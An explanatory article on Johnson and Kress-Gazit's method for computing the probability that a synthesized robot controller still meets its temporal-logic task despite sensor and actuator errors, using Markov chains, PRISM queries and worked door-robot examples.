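# Johnson and Kress-Gazit on probabilistic guarantees for robots with sensing and actuation errors

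## What a synthesized robot controller guarantees when its hardware is perfect

Robot controller synthesis automatically generates a robot's control program from a mathematical statement of its task. An engineer writes a *specification* of what the robot must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. An algorithm then either builds a controller that provably satisfies the specification or reports that no such controller exists. Usually, skilled programmers instead assemble the controller by hand and test it at length, which is slow and lets errors through.

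A robot travels back and forth between a room and a hall, and may go through the door between them only when it is open. A synthesis algorithm can produce a controller for this robot, along with a proof that it never drives at a closed door. But the proof assumes perfect hardware, and the sensor that detects whether the door is open can make mistakes. Between 2011 and 2015, Benjamin Johnson and Hadas Kress-Gazit, roboticists at Cornell University, worked out how to compute the probability that such a robot still does its task when its sensors and motors make errors, and how to suggest changes that may raise that probability. Their procedure starts from a controller designed for perfect hardware.

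### Stating the task in temporal logic

The specification describes the world with *propositions*, statements that are true or false at any moment. Three are enough for the door robot: *open* (the door is open), *room* (the robot is in the room) and *hall* (the robot is in the hall). The environment controls the first, and the robot controls the other two. A state assigns true or false to all three, and the robot's history is an infinite sequence of states.

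Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such sequences. To the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (⇒) and "if and only if" (⇔) it adds operators for time:

- ○*open*: the door is open in the next state.
- □*room*: the robot is in the room in this state and in every later one ("always").
- ◇*hall*: the robot is in the hall now or at some later point ("eventually").
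- *room* U *open*: the door is open now or later, and until then the robot is in the room ("until").

Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ".

The rule about the door is a *safety condition*, a requirement that something bad never happens:

□(¬○*open* ⇒ (○*room* ⇔ *room*))

The formula means that whenever the door is closed in the next state, the robot is in the room in the next state if and only if it is there now, so it stays put. The formula refers to the door's next value because the robot senses before it acts, so its next move can depend on the new reading. In *Where's Waldo?*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used a very similar formula to make a robot stop once it had found the person it was searching for.

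A robot that never moves satisfies the safety condition perfectly. To get any work out of it, the engineer needs a *liveness condition*, a requirement that the robot reach a goal again and again:

□◇*hall*

At every point in the sequence, the robot will be in the hall at some later point, so it visits the hall infinitely often. A second condition, □◇*room*, requires it to return to the room infinitely often too.

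*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) formally defines safety and liveness properties for LTL. A sequence that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. With a liveness property, any finite beginning can still continue into a sequence that satisfies it. Someone watching the robot for an hour could therefore see it break the door rule, but could not establish, however long they watched, that it will never visit the hall again.

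### Assumptions, guarantees and the game against the environment

No controller can get the door robot to the hall if the door never opens, so the specification has to include an assumption about the door. The specification has the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ, where φₑ contains the assumptions about the environment and φₛ the requirements on the robot. Each side has an initial condition, safety conditions and liveness conditions.

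| | Environment (assumed) | Robot (required) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | ¬*open* | *room* ∧ ¬*hall* |
| Safety | none | □(○*room* ⇔ ¬○*hall*) and □(¬○*open* ⇒ (○*room* ⇔ *room*)) |
| Liveness | □◇*open* | □◇*room* and □◇*hall* |

The first safety formula in the right-hand column only ensures that the robot is in one place at a time. Specifications of this shape go by the name *generalized reactivity (1)*, or GR(1), after the form of their liveness part:

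(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) ⇒ (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

The specification requires the robot's guarantees to hold if the assumptions about the environment hold, so it is also satisfied whenever those assumptions are false. If someone locks the door for good, the formula is true whatever the robot does, and the proof no longer guarantees anything about its behavior. The robot could also make an assumption false itself. If the door could open only while the robot stood clear of it, a robot that blocked the door forever would make the assumption □◇*open* false and satisfy the specification without ever doing its job. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, acknowledge that the robot itself may be what keeps the environment from reaching its goals.

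Synthesis treats the specification as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment chooses the next values of its propositions, and then the robot chooses its own. The safety conditions define the legal moves, and the liveness implication determines who wins. The algorithm looks for a strategy with which the robot wins against every legal sequence of environment moves. If it finds one, it outputs the strategy as an *automaton*, a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each state is labeled with the values of the robot's propositions, and each transition with the environment values under which the robot takes it.

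The door robot's controller needs only two states, one for the room and one for the hall. It switches states when the next reading is "open" and stays in the same state when the reading is "closed". The controller satisfies the specification because the robot crosses only on "open", and the door is assumed to be open infinitely often (□◇*open*), so the robot reaches both goals infinitely often. Without that assumption, the door could stay shut forever, and the algorithm reports that the specification is unrealizable.

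Such a report can itself be useful. In their 2009 paper, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a simulated robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points through a workspace of 35 regions, under ten extra rules. An early version of one rule required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another rule required the same for dogs, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. A robot that met both animals at once could not obey all three. The algorithm produced no automaton, which exposed the contradiction before anyone ran the robot. With hand-written code, the contradiction might have gone unnoticed until the robot met a dog and a cat together.

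An automaton has transitions only for the environment behaviour that the specification allows. In another example from the same paper, a robot searches four of twelve regions for a character called Nemo, on the assumption that the sensor's reading can change only in those four. If the robot sensed Nemo in region 9, which is not one of the four, the automaton would have no suitable transition, and execution would most likely halt. Johnson and Kress-Gazit later had to deal with this gap, because a faulty sensor can easily produce a reading that the specification rules out.

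### Why the restricted logic

Full LTL would let engineers write a wider range of tasks, but synthesis from it is extremely slow. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton and then makes that automaton deterministic. Bloem and colleagues explain that these two steps make the running time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2^n) is 256 when n is 3 and more than four billion when n is 5. This complexity discouraged many practitioners from using synthesis at all.

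With GR(1) specifications, synthesis time is polynomial in the number of states, n. The 2009 paper gives it as O(n³). This is an enormous improvement, but synthesis can still be slow because each additional proposition can double the number of states. Twenty propositions allow about a million states. In 2009, an ordinary desktop computer took a few seconds to generate an automaton with a few hundred states and about an hour to generate one with 50,000.

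The restriction also limits which tasks can be specified. GR(1) cannot express ◇□φ, the requirement that φ eventually become true and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that most of the tasks they encountered fit the restricted form, either directly or after some rewriting. Robot tasks tend to divide naturally into assumptions, rules and recurring goals.

### What the proof takes for granted

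The argument so far has been only about propositions. Whether it also applies to the door depends on the hardware. Kress-Gazit and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensors are perfect, meaning that "they always provide the correct and accurate state of the world", and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

They also idealize actuation. The automaton chooses only the next region. A low-level controller produces the motion, and it provably drives the robot from any point in its current region into the chosen neighbouring one. The proof assumes the equation of motion ṗ = u, which means that the robot's velocity is exactly the commanded velocity, and this fails when wheels slip. Other actions, such as operating a camera, are assumed to switch on and off on command.

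In the door robot's specification, the proposition *open* stands for both the state of the door and the sensor's reading. This works with perfect sensing because the two always agree. Once they can differ, the proof holds only for the readings. It still shows that the robot never sets off through the door unless its sensor reads "open", but not that the door is actually open. A false "open" sends the robot into a closed door. A false "closed" only delays it, unless the sensor is stuck on "closed", in which case the readings violate the assumption □◇*open* and the robot waits forever. Because these errors have different effects, how often the robot fails depends on the task and the controller as well as the accuracy of the sensor.

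In *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) define a synthesized controller as correct in the sense that the system satisfies its specification, at the model's level of abstraction, in any environment that the model includes. They add that "this does not mean that a robot will never fail". Success on the physical robot depends on how faithful the model is.

The definition covers more than faulty hardware. The door robot's model has two locations and a crossing that takes a single step, so it has no state in which the door swings shut while the robot is halfway across the threshold, and a perfect sensor would not add one. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, point out that assumptions about the environment can also fail while the robot is running, because of modelling errors or unforeseen operating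 conditions. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, still list perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

The guarantee is still useful because it rules out failures caused by errors in the control logic. The remaining failures come from mismatches between the model and the world. Some of these are hard to anticipate, but sensor and actuator errors are easier to handle because engineers can often estimate how frequently they occur.

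### From a proof to a probability

When errors occur with known frequencies, we can ask how likely the robot is to satisfy its specification. The standard model for this is a *discrete-time Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state. The probabilities out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system got there. *Probabilistic model checking* computes the exact probability that such a chain satisfies a formula, which is the total probability of all the paths on which the formula is true. In a small example with invented numbers and perfect hardware, the robot waits in the room, and the door is open with probability 0.3 at each step. The chain has a "waiting" state, which the robot leaves with probability 0.3 per step, and a "crossed" state, where for this purpose it remains. The probability that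 the robot has crossed within three steps is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the probability that it crosses eventually, ◇*hall*, is 1.

Johnson and Kress-Gazit applied this tool to controllers that an algorithm had already synthesized on the assumption of perfect hardware. They addressed the sources of error one at a time in a series of papers. Other researchers instead build the probabilities into synthesis and search for the controller most likely to succeed.

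Johnson and Kress-Gazit first studied sensor error. Their 2011 paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, dropped the assumption of perfect sensing and computed the probability that a controller still satisfies a set of temporal logic formulas. They followed it with a journal article on the same problem, *Probabilistic guarantees for high-level robot behavior in the presence of sensor error* (*Autonomous Robots*, 2012). *Analyzing and revising high-level robot behaviors under actuator error*, presented at the IROS robotics conference in 2013, turned to imperfect actuation and added a preliminary method for automatically generating changes to the specification. In 2015, the *International Journal of Robotics Research* published their article *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for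 robots with sensing and actuation errors*, which puts both kinds of error into one model and suggests changes to low-level components as well as to the task.

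## Modelling a robot whose sensors and actuators sometimes fail

To turn the door robot into a Markov chain, we need a probability for everything that can happen in a single step. The synthesized controller provides none of these numbers, since it only determines what the robot attempts after each sensor reading. In *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors*, Johnson and Kress-Gazit combine the controller's automaton with three sets of probabilities:

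- how likely the environment is to move from its current state to each possible next state;
- how likely the sensors are to report each value, given the true state of the environment;
- how likely the robot is to end up in each state, given what it attempted.

The automaton connects the sensors to the motors. It takes a reading, right or wrong, and selects an attempt, which then succeeds or fails.

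### Separating what is true from what the robot senses

If the single proposition *open* stands for both the door and the sensor's reading, no state can describe a closed door that the sensor reports as open. Adding a *sensor proposition* to record what the robot perceives solves this, because the original proposition can then record only what is true. For the door robot, the sensor proposition is *reads-open*.

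The two propositions allow four combinations, and two of them are errors. In a false positive, the door is closed and the sensor reads "open". In a false negative, the door is open and the sensor reads "closed". The rule about the door now has two versions:

□(¬○*reads-open* ⇒ (○*room* ⇔ *room*))

□(¬○*open* ⇒ (○*room* ⇔ *room*))

The synthesis proof covers only the first, and a single false positive can break the second.

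Both error rates are conditional on the true state of the environment. A false positive rate of 0.05 means that the sensor reads "open" 5% of the time when the door is closed. The share of "open" readings that are wrong also depends on how often the door is open. With a false negative rate of 0.10, about 5% of "open" readings are wrong if the door is open half the time, but a third are wrong if it is open only a tenth of the time. The model therefore needs probabilities for the environment as well as for the sensor.

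Sensors that distinguish more than two cases need a larger table of error rates. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each label for each true class of object. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. In one matrix, the car's perception system labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car's controller, like the door robot's, acts as if the label it receives is correct.

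### Algorithm 1: adding sensor errors

The first of the two algorithms in the 2015 paper builds a chain for a robot with faulty sensors and perfect actuators. Each state has three labels: the true values of the environment propositions, their sensed values, and the values of the robot's own propositions.

1. Take each possible next state of the environment, with its probability.
2. For each of these, take each possible sensor reading, with its probability given that environment state, and multiply the two probabilities.
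3. Find the automaton's transition for the *sensed* values. It determines what the robot does next. Add a transition to the chain state with the resulting three labels, and give it the probability from step 2.
4. If the automaton has no transition for the sensed values, borrow one from another automaton state that has the same configuration and the most closely preceding goal.
5. If there is nothing to borrow, add a *sink state*, a state that the model cannot leave.

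Sensor error enters at step 3. The environment changes according to its own probabilities, but the robot acts on the sensor reading. Suppose the door is open with probability 0.5 at each step, whatever it was before. A robot in the room then moves to the state "door open, reads open, robot in the hall" with probability 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. It moves to "door closed, reads open, robot in the hall" with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and in that case it has broken the second version of the door rule.

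Badithela and colleagues build their chain in much the same way, but they need only steps 2 and 3. Whatever is on the sidewalk stays there for the whole run, so the environment has no transitions, and their controller has a response to every label. They define the probability of moving from state s₁ to state s₂ as

Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all labels y that make the controller go from s₁ to s₂,

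where x is the true class of the object and C(y, x) is the matrix entry for label y given x. The sum merges errors that lead to the same action. When the object is not a pedestrian, their perception system labels it correctly with probability 11/15 and reports an empty sidewalk with probability 2/15. A car with a top speed of one cell per step drives on in both cases, so it correctly fails to stop with probability 13/15. Mistaking the object for an empty sidewalk does no harm here. Mistaking it for a pedestrian makes the car stop for no reason.

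### Readings that the specification ruled out

The door robot never needs steps 4 and 5, though some other robots do. Its specification has no safety assumptions about the environment, so its automaton has a transition for either reading in either place.

In a constructed example, a robot patrols three rooms in order, under the assumption that a fire alarm, once on, stays on (□(*alarm* ⇒ ○*alarm*)). If the sensor correctly reads "on" and then wrongly reads "off" at the next step, the automaton has no transition for that sequence, because the specification ruled it out.

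The automaton may still have a usable transition from another state. A controller with several liveness conditions typically pursues its goals in a fixed cycle, so the automaton can contain several states in which the robot is in the same place but heading for different rooms. Some of these states may follow an "off" reading, and those have a transition for another "off". If the robot was heading for the third room, the rule gives priority to a state in which it is heading for the second. The robot may then visit the second room again before it continues to the third. The preceding goal is the safer choice because repeating a goal wastes time, but skipping one would leave part of the task undone.

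Borrowing works only if a suitable state exists. The robot that searches for Nemo has no such state for region 9, because its specification rules out first seeing him there and the robot stays put whenever it sees him, so it never enters the region with a positive reading. A single false positive in region 9 therefore sends the chain into a sink, whereas a human searcher would probably dismiss the impossible reading and continue.

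These conventions are also claims about how the physical robot behaves. If the robot's software halts when a transition is missing, a probability computed with borrowed transitions describes a different and more capable robot, so the engineer has to program the borrowing rule into the robot as well. A sink represents a robot that stops and never resumes, which is reasonable for a probe that nobody can reach but pessimistic for an office robot that someone can reset.

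A sink also affects which formulas are true. Every state of a Markov chain needs a next state, so a sink has a transition back to itself. The model checker PRISM, which Johnson and Kress-Gazit used, by default adds such a loop to any reachable state with no outgoing transitions and logs a warning, since these states can come from modelling mistakes.

The loop freezes the whole model, including the door. A robot stuck in the room never breaks the door rule again, so it can satisfy a safety condition despite having broken down. If the door is frozen shut, even the complete specification is true, because the assumption □◇*open* is false. To count the breakdown as a failure, the engineer has to check the robot's goals directly, for instance □◇*hall*.

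### Algorithm 2: adding actuator errors

The chain so far assumes that every attempt succeeds. Algorithm 2 adds actuator errors to it by splitting its transitions.

1. Multiply the probability of each transition by the probability that the robot achieves what it attempted.
2. For each unintended outcome, take the transition's original probability, multiply it by the probability of that outcome, and send the result to a state whose labels match where the robot actually ended up.
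3. If no state matches, create one and make it a sink.

When a transition is split, the probabilities of its parts add up to the original probability. If an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the transition through the open door, which has probability 0.45, splits into crossing with probability 0.405 and staying in the room with probability 0.045.

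The following table shows a complete step for the door robot, starting in the room. The example and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the 2015 paper. The door is open with probability 0.5, independently at each step. The false positive rate is 0.05, the false negative rate is 0.10, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9. A robot that decides to wait always stays put.

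| Door | Reading | Attempt | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | "open" | cross | crosses | 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| open | "open" | cross | does not move | 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| open | "closed" | wait | waits | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| closed | "open" | cross | hits the closed door | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0225 |
| closed | "open" | cross | does not move | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025 |
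| closed | "closed" | wait | waits | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

Overall, the robot crosses with probability 0.405, hits a closed door with probability 0.0225, tries to move but stays put with probability 0.0475, and waits with probability 0.525. With perfect hardware, it would cross half the time and wait half the time. False negatives lower the probability of crossing by 0.05, and failed moves lower it by another 0.045. A failed move can also offset a sensing error. With perfect motors, the robot would hit the door slightly more often, with probability 0.025, because it would move forward after every false "open" reading.

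In the collision row, "move executed" puts the robot in a state labelled *hall*, although a real robot would still be in the room, because the actuator probabilities depend on what the robot attempted and not on the door. This doesn't affect the door rule, which the robot has broken either way, but a calculation of how often the robot reaches the hall would count the collision as an arrival. To get both numbers right, the engineer has to give the collision its own state or make the actuator probabilities depend on the door.

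The table also assumes that sensor errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, the sensor misses an open door twice in a row with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. If dirt on the lens causes the misses, a second miss is almost certain after the first, so the probability of two in a row is close to 0.10. A single average error rate can't represent this dependence, but the model can do so with an extra proposition for the dirty lens. Badithela and colleagues note that perception systems often perform very differently in scenes that seem similar, for example when the angle of the sun changes.

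Even a clean sensor may be more accurate at one metre from the door than at five, but the model has only one location called "room". *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) identifies this mismatch between discrete models and continuously varying perception as a problem that earlier methods did not address. It replaces single probabilities with intervals, which it estimates from data so that the model is provably conservative. If the door robot's false positive rate lay anywhere between 0.03 and 0.08, for example, its chance of hitting the door in one step would lie between 0.0135 and 0.036. A range is less convenient than one number, but it avoids false precision when the error rate depends on details that the model leaves out.

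### What happens after a failed move

In 4.75% of steps, the robot tries to leave the room but stays there. Whether it gets another chance depends on whether the chain already contains a state in which the robot is in the room with a sensor reading of "open".

In the original task, the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the room. If it reads "open" in the hall, it crosses into the room and ends the step there with an "open" reading. A failed attempt to leave the room leads to the same state. At the next step, the robot takes a new reading and tries again if that reading is "open".

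Now suppose the robot only has to get to the hall and stay there. It leaves the room at the first "open" reading and never returns, so with perfect motors it is never in the room with an "open" reading. If a match requires all three labels to agree, Algorithm 2 finds none and sends the failed move to a sink.

| After one step from the room | Back-and-forth task | One-way task |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed through the open door | 0.405 | 0.405 |
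| Hit the closed door | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| In the room, able to try again | 0.5725 | 0.525 |
| In the room, stuck for good | 0 | 0.0475 |

The door, sensor and motors are the same in both columns. Only the robot with the easier task gets stuck, and solely because that task did not require its controller to handle the situation.

The sink model is probably too pessimistic for a slipping wheel. In one common scheme for executing these automata, the software moves to the next automaton state only when the robot has physically entered the next region. A robot whose wheels slip stays in its old automaton state, takes another reading and tries again, so the retry model describes it better, whatever the task. The sink model is accurate when the robot ends up in a region that is neither the one it was leaving nor the one it was heading for, because the same scheme then stops with an error.

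Later work gives robots better options than stopping. Wong and colleagues synthesize controllers with recovery transitions, which let the robot make progress after a violated assumption where possible. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, change the controller during the run. In their example, a robot plans to drive through an aisle from an assembly area to a loading area, assuming that a nearby obstacle will not move, but the obstacle moves into the aisle. The software detects the violation, weakens the assumption to allow for the move, and finds that no controller can now guarantee the task with the robot's existing skills. It then generates a new skill, a route along a walkway, and synthesizes a controller that uses it. The robot gives up only if no new skill would help. The specification also treats the expected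 result of each skill as an assumption, so a failed movement can trigger the same process.

To analyze such a robot with a Markov chain, an engineer would have to replace the sink states with the recovery behavior, and one fixed automaton would no longer be enough. This kind of recovery also doesn't remove the problem of sensor error. The software checks the assumptions against the state that the sensors report, so it can't distinguish a false reading from a real violation. If the Nemo robot had a false positive in region 9, the software would weaken the assumption that Nemo never appears there, even though that assumption was true.

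## Computing the probability that the task is met, and judging the number

Once the Markov chain is complete, the engineer writes a formula and has a model checker compute the *satisfaction probability*, which is the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. This probability is exact for the chain, but how well it describes the physical robot depends on the error rates used to build the chain.

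### Querying the chain

A query to PRISM, the model checker used in the 2015 paper, has the form `P=? [ … ]`, with a temporal logic formula inside the brackets. PRISM writes F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". Each operator can have a limit on the number of steps, according to PRISM's *Property Specification* page.

Suppose the door robot only has to get from the room to the hall, and it tries again after a failed move. The run ends in one of two states, "crossed" or "collision". Some possible queries are:

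- `P=? [ F "crossed" ]`: how likely is the robot to get through the open door eventually?
- `P=? [ F<=2 "crossed" ]`: how likely is it to do so within two steps?
- `P=? [ G<=2 !"collision" ]`: how likely is it to go two steps without hitting a closed door?

We can answer the first query by hand. With the error rates from the one-step table, the robot crosses with probability 0.405, hits the door with probability 0.0225, and otherwise ends the step where it began. If x is the probability that it eventually crosses, then x = 0.405 + 0.5725x, so x is about 0.947. A larger chain gives one such equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

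A formula such as □◇*hall* needs an extra step. A finite chain eventually enters a group of states it can't leave, and from then on it visits every state in that group again and again. The probability of visiting the hall infinitely often is therefore the probability of ending up in a group that contains a hall state. For more complicated formulas, the model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, which runs alongside the chain and tracks progress towards satisfying the formula.

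### One number or a function

In their 2011 paper, Johnson and Kress-Gazit used two kinds of analysis. *Numerical* analysis takes a fixed value for every error rate and can handle large models. *Parametric* analysis leaves the rates as symbols and gives the probability that the task is met as a function of them. In three examples of varying size, they found unintuitive effects of sensor error that can help engineers design specifications.

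The door robot is small enough to show a function of this kind. Let f be the false positive rate, m the false negative rate and p the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and let the door be open half the time. In each step, the robot hits a closed door with probability 0.5fp and crosses safely with probability 0.5(1 − m)p. The probability that it hits the door before it manages to cross is the first of these divided by their sum:

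f / (1 + f − m)

With a false positive rate of f = 0.05 and a false negative rate of m = 0.10, the probability of a collision is 0.053. Halving f lowers it to 0.027, while halving m lowers it only to 0.050. False negatives still affect safety, because a robot that misses open doors waits longer and has more chances to misread a closed door as open. If the sensor missed half of all open doors, the probability of a collision would rise to 0.091. The reliability of the motors, p, cancels out of the formula because bad motors delay the crossing and the collision equally.

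According to PRISM's *Parametric Model Checking* page, the software derives such functions by eliminating the chain's states one at a time and accounting for each state's incoming and outgoing transitions. This takes a lot of time and memory. For Markov chains, the parametric mode also doesn't support formulas with a step limit. An engineer who needs a step limit can instead repeat the numerical analysis for a range of error rates and plot the results.

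### Why the query needs a time limit

The door rule has to hold forever. The back-and-forth robot satisfies it with probability 1 if its hardware is perfect. With any false positive rate above zero, the robot eventually drives at a closed door, so the probability is 0 for an excellent sensor as well as a terrible one.

A time limit separates them. The following table gives the probability that a robot completes a given number of rounds without a failure, if every round has the same independent risk of failure.

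| Risk per round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0 |

The probability that the robot satisfies a safety condition means little without a time limit. This limit should come from how people use the robot, for example the length of a shift or the time between inspections.

Liveness conditions have the opposite problem. A robot that gets to the hall once a month on average still satisfies □◇*hall* with probability 1, so it is more useful to ask whether it gets there within, say, an hour.

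PRISM can also compute the expected number of steps before the first failure, which doesn't require choosing a limit. For the two robots in the table, the first failure comes after 100 and 10,000 rounds on average. But the first robot has a 63% chance of failing within its first 100 rounds, so an average can make a robot seem more reliable than it is.

### Two steps at the door

The table below compares three versions of the door robot over two steps and over an unlimited number of steps. All three have the same sensor. In the second and third versions, an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9.

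| | Crossed within two steps | Collided within two steps | Crossed eventually | Collided eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect motion | 0.686 | 0.038 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Failed moves, with retries | 0.637 | 0.035 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Failed moves as sinks | 0.618 | 0.034 | 0.853 | 0.047 |

Over two steps, the robot with perfect motion is the most likely to hit the door, but only because the robots with worse motors drive less. In every row, there is one collision for every 18 safe crossings. An engineer who looked only at collisions would wrongly conclude that worse motors make the robot safer.

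Without the time limit, the advantage disappears for the robot that retries. It remains for the robot that gets stuck after a failed move, because 10% of the time that robot breaks down before it crosses or collides.

### A patrol with an adversary

The same effect appears on a larger scale in the main example of the 2015 paper. A robot has to keep visiting three goal regions, G1, G2 and G3, without being in the same region as an adversary. The adversary patrols five regions in the middle of the map, R1 to R5. The synthesized controller has 75 states and, with perfect hardware, always keeps the robot out of the adversary's region. On the way from G1 to G2, the robot goes through R1 when the adversary is in any of the other four regions, and through R2 when the adversary is in R1. On trips to and from G3, it waits until the adversary is in R1 or R2 before entering R3 to R5.

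Johnson and Kress-Gazit computed the probability that the robot avoids the adversary within a time limit, varying the reliability of one component at a time. The probability is 0.933 with a perfect sensor and imperfect motion, and 0.891 with perfect motion and an imperfect sensor. At the error rates in this example, sensing errors alone are more dangerous than motion errors alone.

As motion becomes more reliable, the probability of avoiding the adversary first falls and then rises. A robot that never moves is certain to avoid the adversary, because it stays in G1, where the adversary never goes. The probability falls until an attempted move succeeds about 40% of the time, then rises to 0.891. The paper explains the fall by noting that a robot that rarely manages to move may not reach the dangerous regions before the time limit. The later rise probably occurs because a robot that enters those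 regions is safer if it can follow its planned route through them.

The immobile robot's failure shows in its probability of visiting all three goals at least once within the limit, which is 0. Unreliable motion lowers this probability sharply, but sensing errors barely change it. A robot that is wrong about the adversary's position still travels to its goals, though perhaps at a dangerous moment, unless the error leads to a sink state. A sink state also freezes the adversary, so a robot that gets stuck before any meeting counts as safe for the remaining time, which can inflate the avoidance probability.

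The engineer has to put both requirements into a single formula to find out how often the robot does its whole job, because the two separate probabilities give only a range. If the robot avoided the adversary in 90% of runs and reached all its goals in 90% of runs, it could do both in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on how often the two failures coincide.

### Where the error rates come from

The 2015 paper suggests estimating the probabilities from experiments or simulations. The group has used both in its work on autonomous cars. Campbell, Kress-Gazit and Snavely explain the motivation for that work in *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics*. In the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, small perception mistakes spread into the planning software and caused near misses and small accidents. Johnson, Havlak and colleagues (2012) analyzed an autonomous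 car using statistics from a simulation of its surroundings and sensors in *Execution and analysis of high-level tasks with dynamic obstacle anticipation*. *Experimental Evaluation and Formal Analysis of High-Level Tasks with Dynamic Obstacle Anticipation* (Johnson, Havlak and colleagues, 2017) reports follow-up experiments on a full-sized vehicle.

Simulations can easily produce large amounts of data, but they miss any source of error that the programmers left out. Experiments include the real sources of error but often yield too little data for a precise estimate. Suppose an engineer tests the door sensor 100 times with the door closed and gets five false positives. The natural estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With m still at 0.10, the formula f / (1 + f − m) gives a collision probability between 1.8% and 11.1% for those rates. PRISM could compute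 either figure to many decimal places, but the engineer can't determine from the test data which is closer to the truth.

More data from the same place won't help if conditions change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models a vision system whose errors depend on a distribution of environments, so its transition probabilities are unknown and have to come from data. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models a car's missed detections as a Markov chain with known rates, and lists that assumption as a limitation because the rates may vary with weather, traffic and lighting.

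An average over different conditions can hide the dangerous ones. If the door sensor has a false positive rate of 1% on four days out of five and 21% on the fifth, when the sun is low, its average rate is 5%. The collision probability is about 1% on the ordinary days and 19% on the fifth. An operator who knew this could keep the robot parked when the sun was low. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids this by building a separate model of perception errors for each environmental condition.

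Errors can also be correlated from one step to the next, in which case the usual assumption of independence can make the robot look more dangerous or safer than it is. For example, one sensor might give a false "open" in 5% of readings at random, while another is faulty all day on 5% of days and reads "open" throughout. If the robot spends 20 steps in front of a closed door, the probability of at least one false "open" is 64% with the first sensor and 5% with the second. Making the robot wait for two "open" readings in a row would help a lot with the random errors but not at all with the all-day fault.

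### Using a range of probabilities

PRISM also accepts intervals in place of exact error rates. According to PRISM's *Uncertain Models* page, the query `P=?` then becomes `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`, which return the lowest and highest probabilities the intervals allow. If the door sensor's false positive rate is between 0.03 and 0.08, the probability that the robot hits the door before crossing is between 0.032 and 0.082.

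An interval can mean that the rate has one fixed but unknown value (*static* uncertainty) or that it can take a different value within the interval at every step (*dynamic* uncertainty). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, notes that the two interpretations agree on the probability of eventually reaching a state. With a step limit they can differ, and the dynamic interpretation then gives the wider range.

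The dynamic interpretation also covers some correlated errors, since the error rate at each step may depend on what happened before, as long as it stays inside the interval. With the dirty lens, the probability of a second miss is far outside an interval such as 0.05 to 0.15, so the computed range doesn't apply to that robot.

Using a separate interval for each transition can be too pessimistic, because this approach doesn't account for the fact that one sensor's error rate may affect many transitions. Badings (2025) instead describes the transition probabilities as functions of shared parameters. The analysis covers the worst case if the engineer knows only which parameter values are possible, and it can use a probability distribution over those values if the engineer has one.

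When the interval for an error rate includes zero, the computed probability can be uninformative. If a sensor produces no false positives in 100 tests, its true false-positive rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but could be zero. The back-and-forth robot never hits a closed door if the rate is zero, but eventually hits one if the rate is even slightly higher. The computed probability of meeting the door rule without a time limit therefore ranges from 0 to 1.

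*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters whether an interval includes zero. It studies models in which a controller also chooses between actions, and treats the uncertainty as an opponent that picks the worst probabilities from the intervals. If every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, the opponent can make a transition rare but can't remove it. The model checker can then use the transitions alone, without their exact probabilities, to identify the states from which success is certain or impossible. If an interval includes zero, the opponent can remove that transition, and the analysis becomes a harder problem that resembles a game. Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms for the easier case on drone models with up to 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. Their tests included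 GR(1) specifications, the type that the door robot has.

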